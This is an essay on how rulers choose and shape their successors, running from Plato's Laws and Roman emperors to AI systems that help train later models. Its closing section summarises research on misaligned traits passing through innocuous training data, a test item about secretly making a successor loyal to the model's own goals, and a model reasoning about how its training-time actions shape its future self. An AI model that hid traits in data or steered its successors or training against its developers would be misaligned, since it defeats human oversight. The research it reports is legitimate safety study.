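The dispute over the Council's power comes from the end of the dialogue, where the Athenian says that if the Council comes into being, "we must hand over to it the State" (969b). Ernest Barker and George Klosko took this to mean that philosophers would rule Magnesia much as they ruled Kallipolis. Klosko accepted that this reading makes the *Laws* badly inconsistent, since Plato has already divided power among many offices. Glenn Morrow thought the Council would work mainly through influence, because its members include leading officials and its younger companions will go on to hold many offices.

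In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bobonich and Meadows leave room for an intermediate reading, in which the Council has real authority but falls well short of absolute rule. Bury's translation gives Klosko some support, because in it the members decide their own powers once the Council is properly formed (968c). But the intermediate reading fits the rest of the *Laws* best, because an absolute Council would expose its members to the corruption that the Athenian says no human being can resist.

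### Did Plato change his mind?

On the traditional view, Plato believed that philosophers could rule when he wrote the *Republic*, but he lost this belief in Syracuse and turned to law. The *Laws* appears to confirm this view when the Athenian calls Magnesia the second-best city, after one in which friends hold everything in common (739a–e). Scholars called developmentalists think that Plato's opinions changed over his career, while unitarians think that they stayed much the same.

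Gregory Vlastos suggested that Plato's experience with Dionysius II taught him that absolute power would corrupt even a philosopher. Bobonich and Meadows object that it would have been irrational to draw this lesson from Dionysius, who was badly brought up and never became a philosopher. Dion would be a better case, but Vlastos himself thought Dion was a good man whom his associates destroyed.

They also deny that the best city in this passage is Kallipolis. In the best city everyone shares property and families, and the citizens farm the land in common, whereas in Kallipolis only the guardians share property and families, and farmers and craftsmen keep their own land and households. Paul Natorp made this point in 1895, but most supporters of the traditional view have ignored it. If he was right, Plato never says in the *Laws* that Kallipolis is better than Magnesia.

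Christopher Rowe, in *Killing Socrates*, criticises treating the *Statesman* as a halfway stage between the *Republic* and the *Laws*. He thinks readers should first take a philosopher's arguments seriously and bring in other explanations only when that fails. In all three works, a ruler with real knowledge would be better than any law, but such rulers are extremely rare. Plato had already made Kallipolis fall for lack of them in the *Republic*, so he did not need a disappointment in Sicily to learn that they might run out.

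But the unitarians have trouble with the claim that power would corrupt even a man of knowledge, because the *Republic* relies on the opposite. Its philosophers are safe rulers because they have seen something better than power and would rather not rule (520e–521b). A unitarian could reply that they also own no property and have passed decades of tests, so the Athenian does not have them in mind. But the Athenian makes no exception for them, beyond allowing that there may be a trace of such a nature somewhere. Plato seems to have still believed that knowledge should rule, but lost confidence that education could make anyone safe to trust with absolute power.

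### Can the Council find its own successors?

The Council avoids some of the weaknesses of Kallipolis. Membership does not depend on when someone was conceived. Companions join one at a time, so a bad choice affects only one seat, whereas a mistimed marriage festival in Kallipolis spoils a whole group of births. Whoever proposes a companion is also held responsible for that choice.

Poor judges may still choose more poor judges, and the long-run result depends on how often good members replace bad ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good member picks a bad successor 5% of the time. If bad members always pick bad successors, the share of good members after *n* generations is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below half after fourteen generations and continues towards zero. If bad members choose well half the time, the bad share settles at about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55).

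Magnesia makes this happen in several ways. Nobody passes automatically from companion to senior member. The senior places go mostly to people who have won elections or public awards, so the citizens help choose who fills them. The other members can reject a bad proposal, and the observers bring back standards from abroad. The rulers of Kallipolis had no such outside help once they lost the ability to test the metals.

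These checks weaken when the city's education decays, because the citizens who vote, the members who approve and the observers who travel have all been through the same schools, and their judgement declines together. The laws might still preserve the city through a bad period, but only if that generation does not change them. Plato's text is unclear about how far later citizens may change the code. Some passages suggest that it should become almost fixed, while others require continual improvement. A fixed code would stop bad successors from spoiling good laws, but it would also stop good successors from correcting bad ones.

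The Council also needs a first generation of teachers, and Magnesia has none. The Athenian offers to help and hopes to find others who will, but he admits that it is hard to discover what the members should learn or to find someone who already knows. He tells Cleinias that they must stake the whole constitution on a throw of the dice and get either three sixes or three ones (968e–969a).

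## Heirs and chosen successors in Rome and in European monarchies

When Plato wrote about disappointing heirs, he could draw on a few Athenian families, the kings of Persia and the tyrants of Syracuse. Later writers had the whole history of Rome, and modern researchers have compared hundreds of European reigns. This larger record shows what happened both when rulers inherited power and when someone chose them.

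### Heirs who have never known hardship

Polybius, a Greek politician whom the Romans took hostage in 167 BC, wanted to explain how Rome had conquered most of the Mediterranean world in about fifty-three years. He thought the main cause was its constitution, so he interrupted his *Histories* to discuss how constitutions change. *Polybius Book 6.2-11, 43-57* contains part of this discussion in English. He says that Plato and others have covered the subject more fully, but in arguments too subtle for most readers, so he offers a shorter version.

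Polybius describes a cycle in which kingship turns into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy, and democracy into mob rule, until the people find a new master and the cycle starts again. In his account, each decline begins when people who inherit power replace those who earned it.

The first true kings rule because their subjects trust their judgement. People leave power with the king's descendants because they expect sons born to and raised by such a man to share his principles. The early kings eat and dress much like everyone else. Their heirs inherit safety and plenty, so they give in to their appetites, dress to look superior and let nobody refuse their advances. The noblest of their subjects then conspire against them.

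The conspirators govern well as an aristocracy, but their sons have never known misfortune or lived as other people's equals. Some turn to making money, others to drink and rape. The people throw them out, and the democracy that follows lasts as long as some citizens remember oligarchy. By the time of the founders' grandchildren, freedom is so familiar that nobody values it. Rich men who want to stand out bribe the voters, and the voters learn to live off other people's property.

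Unlike Plato's first bad rulers, the heirs in Polybius may have good natures. They lack their fathers' experience of tyranny because their fathers succeeded in ending it. Plato said something similar about the Persian princes. In one way this diagnosis is gloomier than the Muses', because a city might get better at timing marriages, but it cannot put its children under a tyrant to teach them what tyranny is like.

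The Romans had a partial substitute, which Polybius describes (VI.53–54). When a distinguished man died, his family brought out the masks of its famous ancestors, and men of similar build wore them in the funeral procession. A son or other relative then recounted what the dead man and each ancestor had done, so that the young would want the same glory. Plato would probably have approved of teaching the young this way, but less of teaching them to love honour, as the timocrats did.

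Polybius names no city that went through the whole cycle. He also overstates how reliably hardship produces good rulers. Dionysius I, for example, came to power during a desperate war but did not become a good king.

### The mixed constitution

Polybius's remedy was to combine kingship, aristocracy and democracy in one constitution. Lane (2026), in *Plato to Polybius on Constitutional Change*, distinguishes three things that Greek writers meant by such a mixture. The elements could blend like the ingredients of a cake, sit side by side, or check one another, which is what Polybius had in mind. He thought every simple constitution contains its own vice, as iron does rust and timber does woodworm, and that only pressure from the other elements can keep the vice from growing.

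In Rome, two consuls elected for a year commanded the armies. The Senate, whose members had held high office and served for life, controlled the treasury. The people passed laws, chose officials and decided on war and peace. If the consuls, the Senate or the people grew overbearing, the other two could obstruct them. Polybius believed that Lycurgus had designed a similar balance for Sparta by reasoning, while the Romans had arrived at theirs by learning from disasters.

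This arrangement limits what a bad heir can do, though it does not make heirs any better. A foolish consul had a colleague with equal power and a Senate that controlled his funds, and he left office within a year. In Kallipolis nobody outside the ruling class can overrule it, so the quality of government depends on who is admitted to that class.

Polybius still expected Rome to decline (VI.57), and Lane stresses that he blamed its success, not a flaw in the balance. Once a state has survived great dangers and has no rival left, long prosperity makes its citizens extravagant and their competition for office too fierce. The people resent the greedy and listen to the flattery of the ambitious, until they refuse to obey the leading men or even accept equality with them. The state then calls itself free and democratic, but the mob rules it. Prosperity corrupts a whole people as it corrupted the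 king's son, and the balance cannot correct this because it affects all three elements at once.

The prediction was partly right. Rivalry among ambitious men did destroy the Republic in the century after Polybius died, but the rivals relied more on armies loyal to their own generals than on the mob, and the struggle left Augustus in sole control. Polybius may also have trusted the remedy too much. Lane points out that he passes over Sparta's internal decline in the fourth century BC, which Plato, Xenophon and Aristotle had all noticed.

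### Machiavelli on birth, adoption and election

Niccolò Machiavelli, a former Florentine official, wrote his *Discourses* on Roman history in the 1510s. He adopted Polybius's cycle but blamed inheritance more bluntly, writing that heirs began to degenerate as soon as people made princes by succession instead of by choice (I.2).

His evidence is the Roman emperors (I.10). All those who inherited the empire by birth were bad, he says, except Titus, while those who gained it by adoption were good, like the emperors from Nerva to Marcus Aurelius. The empire fell back into ruin when it returned to heirs by birth. He adds that two able rulers in a row can achieve enormous things, as Philip of Macedon and his son Alexander did (I.20). A republic should achieve even more, because elections can give it an endless succession of able leaders.

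Neither adoption nor election reliably gave Rome good leaders. Tiberius and Nero both became emperor through adoption. Claudius adopted Nero in AD 50, placing him ahead of Claudius's own son Britannicus, who was younger. The Republic elected some poor commanders, including Varro, one of the two consuls whose army Hannibal destroyed at Cannae in 216 BC.

Rome recovered from Cannae and won the war, and Polybius thought its constitution was close to perfect in those years. Elections may have helped less by finding great men than by limiting a bad consul such as Varro to a year in office, when an equally bad king might have ruled for thirty.

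### From Nerva to Commodus

Long before Machiavelli, the historian Tacitus, writing under Trajan, had the emperor Galba make the case for adoption in a speech set in AD 69. Galba says that being born to a ruler is a matter of luck, while adoption leaves room for judgement. He adopted a young nobleman called Piso. Five days later, soldiers killed them both on behalf of Otho, who had expected Galba to choose him.

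The famous series began in AD 96, when conspirators murdered Domitian and the Senate gave power to Nerva, an elderly senator.

| Emperor | Reign | Age when adopted | Living son when he settled the succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerva | 96–98 | Not adopted | None |
| Trajan | 98–117 | About 44 | None |
| Hadrian | 117–138 | 41 | None |
| Antoninus Pius | 138–161 | 51 | None, both having died |
| Marcus Aurelius | 161–180 | 16 | Commodus |

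The last column contains the standard objection to Machiavelli, which is that none of the four emperors who adopted a successor had a living son to pass over. Romans of good family usually adopted when they had no heir. Marcus, the first of these emperors to have a living son, left him the empire. The four also chose from a small circle. Hadrian's father was Trajan's cousin, and Marcus was the nephew of Antoninus's wife.

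The choices did not always come from calm judgement either. Nerva adopted Trajan, who commanded an army on the Rhine, soon after the imperial guard had held Nerva prisoner in his own palace. The historian Cassius Dio believed that Trajan never adopted Hadrian and that Trajan's wife arranged the succession as Trajan was dying. Hadrian first chose Lucius Aelius, who died within two years. Hadrian then adopted Antoninus, on condition that Antoninus adopt Marcus and Aelius's son.

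The objection shows that the emperors had no principle of choosing the best man, but not that choosing was useless. Emperors without sons had to look for someone else, and three times out of four they chose a man over forty with a long public career. Commodus, by contrast, became sole emperor at eighteen. Some of the advantage that Machiavelli credited to adoption may have come from age and experience, which a state could also require in other ways.

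Marcus came closer than any other emperor to being one of Plato's philosopher-rulers. According to an ancient but unreliable biography, he was always quoting Plato's remark that cities flourish when philosophers rule. But in his notebook, the *Meditations*, he told himself not to hope for Plato's republic (IX.29). He hired good teachers for Commodus and made him co-emperor at fifteen. After Marcus died, Commodus left the government to favourites, executed senators and performed as a gladiator. Conspirators had him strangled on the last day of 192, and civil war followed.

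Dio, who sat in the Senate under Commodus, describes him as a simple and cowardly young man who became the slave of his companions, not as wicked by nature. In this account Commodus is closer to the good father's son in Book VIII, whom bad company spoils, than to the badly born children of the Muses' speech. Dio nevertheless uses Plato's metals, perhaps without meaning to, when he writes that Rome passed from a kingdom of gold to one of iron and rust.

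Marcus may have had no safe alternative. If he had adopted someone other than his son Commodus, any discontented general could have backed Commodus as a rival, and the new emperor would have had a strong motive to kill him. Ancient historians say that Nero poisoned Britannicus for this reason. Marcus could reasonably have preferred the risk of a bad ruler to the risk of a civil war, although Commodus did rule badly and civil war followed his death.

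### What an incapable king cost

Five emperors are too few to support a general conclusion. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied monarchs from all the major European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. They built on the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who in 1906 and 1913 graded rulers on intelligence and their states on performance. For 339 reigns in thirteen states, Woods judged 123 rulers clearly capable, 128 clearly incapable and 88 neither.

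Birth therefore produced a clearly capable ruler about 36% of the time. If each ruler's ability were independent of the previous ruler's, two capable rulers in a row would occur about 13% of the time (0.36²), and five in a row about 0.6%. Real reigns are not independent, since fathers and sons share genes, tutors and advisers, but these figures may help explain why Machiavelli thought two good princes in succession worth remarking on.

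States performed better under rulers whom Woods rated as more able, by 0.62 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability. On its own this proves little, because Woods graded both the rulers and the states, and a king tends to seem more able when his country is prospering.

To get round this, Ottinger and Voigtländer needed something that affected rulers' ability without affecting their states in any other way, and they used inbreeding. Royal families had married their relatives for centuries, and the children of relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance that both copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for the child of first cousins, 12.5% for the child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for the child of a brother and sister. Thrones passed by birth, so an inbred heir usually became king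 whatever he was like.

For the 238 monarchs with known family trees, the calculation has three steps:

1. When inbreeding was one standard deviation higher, the ruler's ability was 0.314 standard deviations lower.
2. The state's performance was 0.253 standard deviations lower.
3. If inbreeding harmed the state only by making the ruler less able, one standard deviation of ability was worth 0.253 ÷ 0.314, or about 0.81, standard deviations of performance.

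The same method gives a gain of about 16% in territory and 14% in urban population over a reign. These results don't depend on Woods's opinion of how a state was doing.

A royal couple might have married within the family because their kingdom was already in trouble, and that trouble could explain the bad reign that followed. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the calculation using only the "hidden" inbreeding that came from marriages in earlier generations, and got similar results. Woods believed that marriage among successful dynasties bred superior rulers, so his prejudice should have made harm from inbreeding harder to find. Inbreeding may have damaged a king's temperament as well as his intelligence, but Ottinger and Voigtländer attribute about three quarters of the harm to intelligence, in an estimate they call exploratory.

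This evidence measures the harm done by an incapable ruler. It does not show that an elected king would have done better, because nearly everyone in the sample inherited the throne. It also does not show how often able fathers have able sons, which was only assumed in the earlier example of the guardians' children.

Ability also differs from wisdom. Territory counts as success here, whereas Socrates tells his guardians to let the city grow only as long as it can stay united (423b–c). A gifted conqueror would score well even if he were one of Plato's timocrats. The closest evidence of wisdom is that capable rulers fought fewer foreign wars and won a larger share of their battles.

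### The Spanish Habsburgs

The most inbred king in the sample was Charles II of Spain, who reigned from 1665 to 1700. His inbreeding coefficient was about 25%, as high as for the child of a brother and sister. His parents were uncle and niece, which accounts for about half of that figure, and the rest came from earlier marriages between relatives among his ancestors.

Alvarez, Ceballos and Quinteiro (2009), in *The Role of Inbreeding in the Extinction of a European Royal Dynasty*, traced the Spanish Habsburgs through sixteen generations and more than 3,000 people. Nine of the kings' eleven marriages were to third cousins or closer relatives. The inbreeding coefficient rose from 2.5% for Philip I, the founder of the dynasty, to 25.4% for Charles II. The royal families had 34 children between 1527 and 1661, and half died before the age of ten.

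Alvarez and colleagues estimate that inbreeding at the level of first cousins lowered a child's chance of surviving to ten by about 18%. The margin of error is wide because the estimate is based on only 51 pregnancies in eight families. Charles could not speak until he was four or walk until he was eight, and neither of his marriages produced a child. The researchers suggest that two rare inherited disorders would explain most of his symptoms, but call this speculative.

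Bad luck also contributed. Philip II and Philip IV each had a wife who was not a close relation. Only daughters survived from Philip II's marriage, and the heir from Philip IV's died young. Both kings then married their nieces to get a son.

The Habsburgs resemble the guardians in the Muses' speech more closely than any other rulers in this history. They carefully planned their marriages to keep their inheritance in the family, but did harm because they did not understand what governs good and bad births. People at the time even saw such marriages as a sign of a pure royal line.

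Inbreeding might have troubled Kallipolis too, though Plato could not have known it. Socrates forbids unions between parents and children, but he lets brothers and sisters marry if the lot pairs them and the oracle at Delphi approves (461e). In a closed group where *N* people become parents in each generation, the coefficient of inbreeding after *t* generations is about 1 − (1 − 1/(2*N*))ᵗ by a standard formula. With 1,000 parents, it would take about 129 generations to reach the level found in children of first cousins. If the rulers bred from only the best 50, it would take seven. Promoting gifted children of farmers and craftsmen would slow this down by bringing in unrelated parents, but the city also loses this protection when it stops testing children for the metals in their souls.

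### Why kingdoms kept to the eldest son

Nearly every European monarchy ended up with primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, even though birth often produced incapable kings. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, explain this by two dangers every autocrat faces. If he names no successor, his supporters have little reason to stay loyal as he ages, because nobody can promise that they will keep their rewards after he dies. But naming a successor gives that person a strong motive to get rid of him.

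The economist Gordon Tullock had suggested that an eldest son solves both problems, because everyone knows who the next king will be and the son is young enough to wait. A brother of nearly the same age may not live long enough to inherit. Kokkonen and Sundell tested the idea on 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if rivals at home murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war.

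| | Eldest son inherits | Election | Brothers inherit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age at accession | 26 | 30 | 35 |

Perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture. To test this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state with itself before and after it changed its succession law, and found that the risk of deposition was still about two thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. This weakens the objection, but a dynasty may also change the law just as its position is improving for other reasons.

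Although primogeniture brought a gain in security, for the first two or three centuries it also seems to have made it more likely that a foreign enemy would depose the king. It became an advantage against foreign enemies only later. Kokkonen and Sundell suggest that young and inept kings fared badly in war until long internal peace had made their states stronger. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* likewise credits election and inheritance by brothers with supplying adult kings who were readier for battle.

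Ten of the nineteen states that always used primogeniture survived to 1800, and only one of the other nine fell to conquest. All eleven that never adopted it disappeared, most of them through conquest. Kokkonen and Sundell call this evidence tentative, and geography may explain much of the difference. Serbia, Bosnia and the Byzantine Empire, all among the states that disappeared, lay in the path of the Ottoman armies.

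These results concern whether kings kept their thrones, not how well they ruled. Rousseau, whom Kokkonen and Sundell quote, thought that people had accepted the risk of being ruled by children and imbeciles to avoid quarrels over choosing good rulers. Charles II, for example, could hardly govern, but his clear right to the throne kept him in place for thirty-five years.

The peace also lasted only while kings had sons. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes the death of a monarch as a moment of danger throughout these centuries, with civil wars and foreign invasions. Acharya and Lee, in *Path Dependence in European Development*, argue that a shortage of male heirs did lasting damage. Distant male relatives fought closer female ones for the crown, the wars wrecked institutions, and nobles who expected a disputed succession may have stopped investing in the state.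 When Charles II of Spain died childless, the European powers fought for more than a decade over who should succeed him.

### When the choice of ruler mattered less

*The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (Besley and Reynal-Querol, 2017) makes the best modern case for inheritance. It classifies national leaders between 1874 and 2004 by family history and finds faster economic growth under hereditary leaders, but only where little else restrained the executive. It compares hereditary rule to an informal contract. A leader who hopes to hand power to a relative has a reason to care what happens after he is gone, which partly makes up for the lack of other controls.

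*The logic of hereditary rule* also finds that families were more likely to lose power when the economy did badly. This supports the idea of a contract, but it also means that the hereditary leaders who lasted were partly selected for their success. Economic growth over a few years is also very different from what Plato meant by ruling well.

In the older monarchies too, a ruler's ability mattered less when other institutions restrained the ruler's power. Ottinger and Voigtländer scored how far parliaments and other bodies limited the monarch in each state each year. Under weak limits, a ruler one standard deviation more able added about 14% to the state's territory, while under substantial limits ability had no detectable effect. In England, the link between a monarch's ability and the country's fortunes disappeared after 1600, as Parliament grew stronger. The estimate for restrained rulers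 is less secure than the main result because inbreeding predicts their ability less reliably, but a separate measure based on how often parliaments met supports the same conclusion.

This is good evidence for Polybius's remedy. A state that limits its rulers can survive a run of poor ones without anyone having to predict which heirs will be good. But the same limits hold back exceptional rulers, who added no more to a restrained state than fools did. Plato accepted the same loss when he settled for written law in the *Statesman*.

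## Value drift from one AI system to the next

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their current systems to help build the next ones. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write prose and code and, increasingly, to carry out long tasks by themselves. A model can write the code that trains its successor, produce some of the examples the successor learns from, and grade the results. The older model therefore shapes part of its successor's character, much as the elders in Kallipolis shaped a young guardian's by arranging his birth, teaching him and testing him.

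Value drift is a gradual, unintended change in what successive AI systems aim at. A model's "values" here are the tendencies that show in its choices, such as whether it admits or hides a mistake, so the problem does not depend on whether machines have feelings or convictions. Researchers call a model misaligned if these tendencies differ from what its developers intend. The Decoder quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as warning that if AI systems come to improve themselves without human help, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose ...".

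Few writers on AI have compared AI systems with Plato's guardians. Those who come closest discuss whether machines should govern people, not how one machine should replace another. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), for example, the philosopher John Danaher compared government by algorithm with rule by those who know best, and asked whether government by algorithm could be legitimate.

### How much of the work AI does

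Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, and relies on the company's own models to rate how much of the work AI was doing.

A month later, Google DeepMind described a smaller role for AI. Its safety report on its model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds that AI has not significantly accelerated research and development from end to end, and that people remain involved even where AI has taken over some parts of the work.

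In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug successor systems. Both statements can be true if AI speeds up many separate tasks while people still set the overall pace, though the statements give very different impressions.

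METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks checking Anthropic's progress from inside the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Even by the low estimates, AI plays a substantial part in producing its successors.

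### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a vast sample of writing, and the result is a base model. In post-training, developers teach it to behave as a helpful assistant. At either stage they may use text that an older model has written, because it is cheap and plentiful.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated text. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything else, and trained a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.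 Lists from a teacher that had not been told it loved owls did not have this effect.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a harmful trait. They trained a teacher to write insecure code, which is known to make a model give malicious answers on other subjects. They had it write lists of numbers and removed any number with sinister associations, such as 666, so an inspector reading the training data would have seen only harmless-looking numbers. Students trained on these lists gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and less than 1% for students of harmless teachers.

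The transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. If both start from the same internal settings and the teacher has changed only slightly, one small step of training on any of the teacher's output never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer.

A toy model with two settings, *A* and *B*, shows how this works. Suppose *A* also controls fondness for owls, and the model's numbers depend on 3*A* + *B*.

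1. The teacher's *A* rises by 0.1, so its numbers rise by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.
2. Training adjusts each of the student's settings in proportion to its effect on the numbers, so *A* moves three times as far as *B*.
3. If *B* rises by 0.03 and *A* by 0.09, the student's numbers rise by 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.3 and match the teacher's.

The student has now picked up nine tenths of the teacher's fondness for owls from numbers alone. In a different base model, the numbers might depend on −3*A* + *B*. Training would lower *A* by 0.09 to produce the same rise of 0.3, making the student less fond of owls than before.

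This condition suggests generating training data with a model from a different base, much as royal families could have reduced their hidden inherited faults by marrying outside the family. But this precaution blocks only hidden transmission. A teacher from any base can still pass on bad habits through text that openly displays them, and a company that develops its models in a series has good reasons to reuse a base. The teachers in the experiments were also given their traits on purpose, so the results show that drift can spread this way, but not how often it does.

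### What a model reads about AI

Pretraining data contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that lie, seize power or refuse to shut down. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing affects the models trained on it. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from scratch, changing only the training text about AI. Models of this size are small by current standards.

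The researchers trained four versions of a model. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from the unfiltered text plus millions of invented documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, which made up about 1% of their training data. The AI characters behaved badly in one set of invented documents and well in the other.

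The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one question, the model imagines designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the goals the developers specified or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left the situations in the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect would spread to them.

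| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had far more effect than bad ones, and they also worked on the held-out questions. Socrates addressed the same problem when he planned the guardians' schooling. He banned stories in which gods fight and deceive, and wanted children to hear about brave and moderate people instead. In this experiment, providing good examples did more than keeping out bad ones.

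Most of the advantage survived post-training. When the researchers instructed the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. In a result Socrates would not have predicted, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, though not as well as the one trained on good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to find and correct.

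Plato's Socrates thought early childhood was decisive, but adding the good examples only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. A developer who notices a bad influence late may still be able to correct it.

These results come from multiple-choice questions, which don't measure how a model behaves during weeks of work. But they bear directly on succession because older AI models wrote both the invented documents used in training the newer models and the questions used to test them.

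The same route could also keep values in place. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the standards developers set for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones, even though the companies present them as provisional. OpenAI, for instance, says it writes its rules for model behaviour with no more than the next three months in mind. If Forethought is right, both good and careless standards may last longer than developers planned.

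### When a system designs its successor

Values might also change because of how a system reasons about them when it designs a successor. This claim rests more on argument than experiment, since no AI system yet designs its successors alone.

Some researchers imagine an advanced AI system with many separate tendencies, including concern for people. It builds a successor with a slightly different understanding of that concern, and the successor does the same. Skill at making tools and a tendency to acquire resources, however, are useful in almost any situation, so whatever process shapes the successors keeps restoring them. After enough generations, only these useful tendencies may remain.

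To illustrate this effect with invented figures, suppose that each tendency has a 10% chance of disappearing at every handover. If nothing restores concern for people, the chance that it lasts through twenty handovers is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a lost talent for acquiring resources has a 50% chance of returning at each handover, the chance that a given generation has it approaches about 83% (0.5 ÷ 0.6) over many handovers.

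Developers currently restore some of what is lost between models. They post-train each new model towards the behaviour they want, whatever its predecessor was like, so concern for people could also return. The argument becomes more worrying as people do less of this work, or if they cannot tell when something needs restoring.

A system may also weigh its values differently when it designs a successor than when it does ordinary work. People who write moral philosophy, for example, often leave out fun because it is hard to defend on paper, even though they care about it in the rest of their lives. They can return to it the same evening, but leaving it out of a successor's design could affect every later generation.

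Reflection can improve values as well. People who once believed slavery was just came to see it as monstrous, and few would now call that change drift. But a system whose values were getting worse might also describe the change as moral progress. It would need a standard outside its current opinions to tell improvement from decline. Plato's philosophers had such a standard in the good itself, and nobody has given an AI system anything comparable.

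### Judging the next generation's work

Kallipolis could not recover once its rulers lost the ability to judge children's souls. To help produce better-behaved successors, AI systems must be able to judge which research is likely to work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that ability by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

A Claude model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers had judged with strong confidence and whose scores differed by at least two points. They compared these judgements with those of other researchers and estimated that a human expert would agree with the recorded answer 77% of the time.

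The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with it on about 55 of 92 pairs, or 60%. Guessing would get 46, and a human about 71. The margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. Nearly all the others scored too close to chance to distinguish from guessing.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, small differences between models mean little, but a model can evidently do very well on other tests without showing good judgement on this one.

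The human standard is not very reliable. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and some of their disagreements arose because one of them had misread a proposal. The 77% figure comes from cases selected because people could agree on them, so the test leaves out many of the hard ones. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When two proposals answered the same question, the models may have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

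*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a related weakness when models wrote the proposals themselves. It compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with papers that human researchers later published. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Proposals unlike anything in the human papers did worst, which suggests they were poor ideas rather than neglected good ones.

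Other evidence is more favourable to AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was as good as the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. However, a next step can usually be judged within hours or days, while a research proposal may take months.

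Much of METR's evidence that AI speeds up research at Anthropic also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica cautions that the evidence may not apply to more complex work. Baig and colleagues make a similar distinction within safety research. Some of it is fairly easy to measure, but finding out whether a model is deceptive, for example, requires working out what the model believes and intends.

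Together these results suggest that AI is most useful for work whose success people know how to measure, and much less reliable at deciding which research is worth doing. The timocrats had a similar blind spot when they kept up physical training but neglected music. A line of AI systems that improved only what it could measure might also seem fine for several generations while something nobody measured got worse.

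### A model that takes its own training into account

Candidates for rule in Kallipolis had no say in how their elders used the results of their tests. A language model's answers during training, however, can change the model, and at least one model sometimes takes this into account.

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describe transcripts of routine tests. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned that developers might use its output for training, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it considered what kind of system it wanted to be in future and acted accordingly. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

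Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. They think a model trained this way may come to reason at length about what its graders are looking for, and then about how the grades will affect it. Another post, *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, reports that models sometimes act with later versions in mind, and that some describe those versions as their own future selves.

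In the Apollo examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it took to be its developers'. A model that resists corruption during training could slow value drift, but the same reasoning would also protect bad goals, much as the trials in Book III would have passed a candidate who was steadfast in a mistake.

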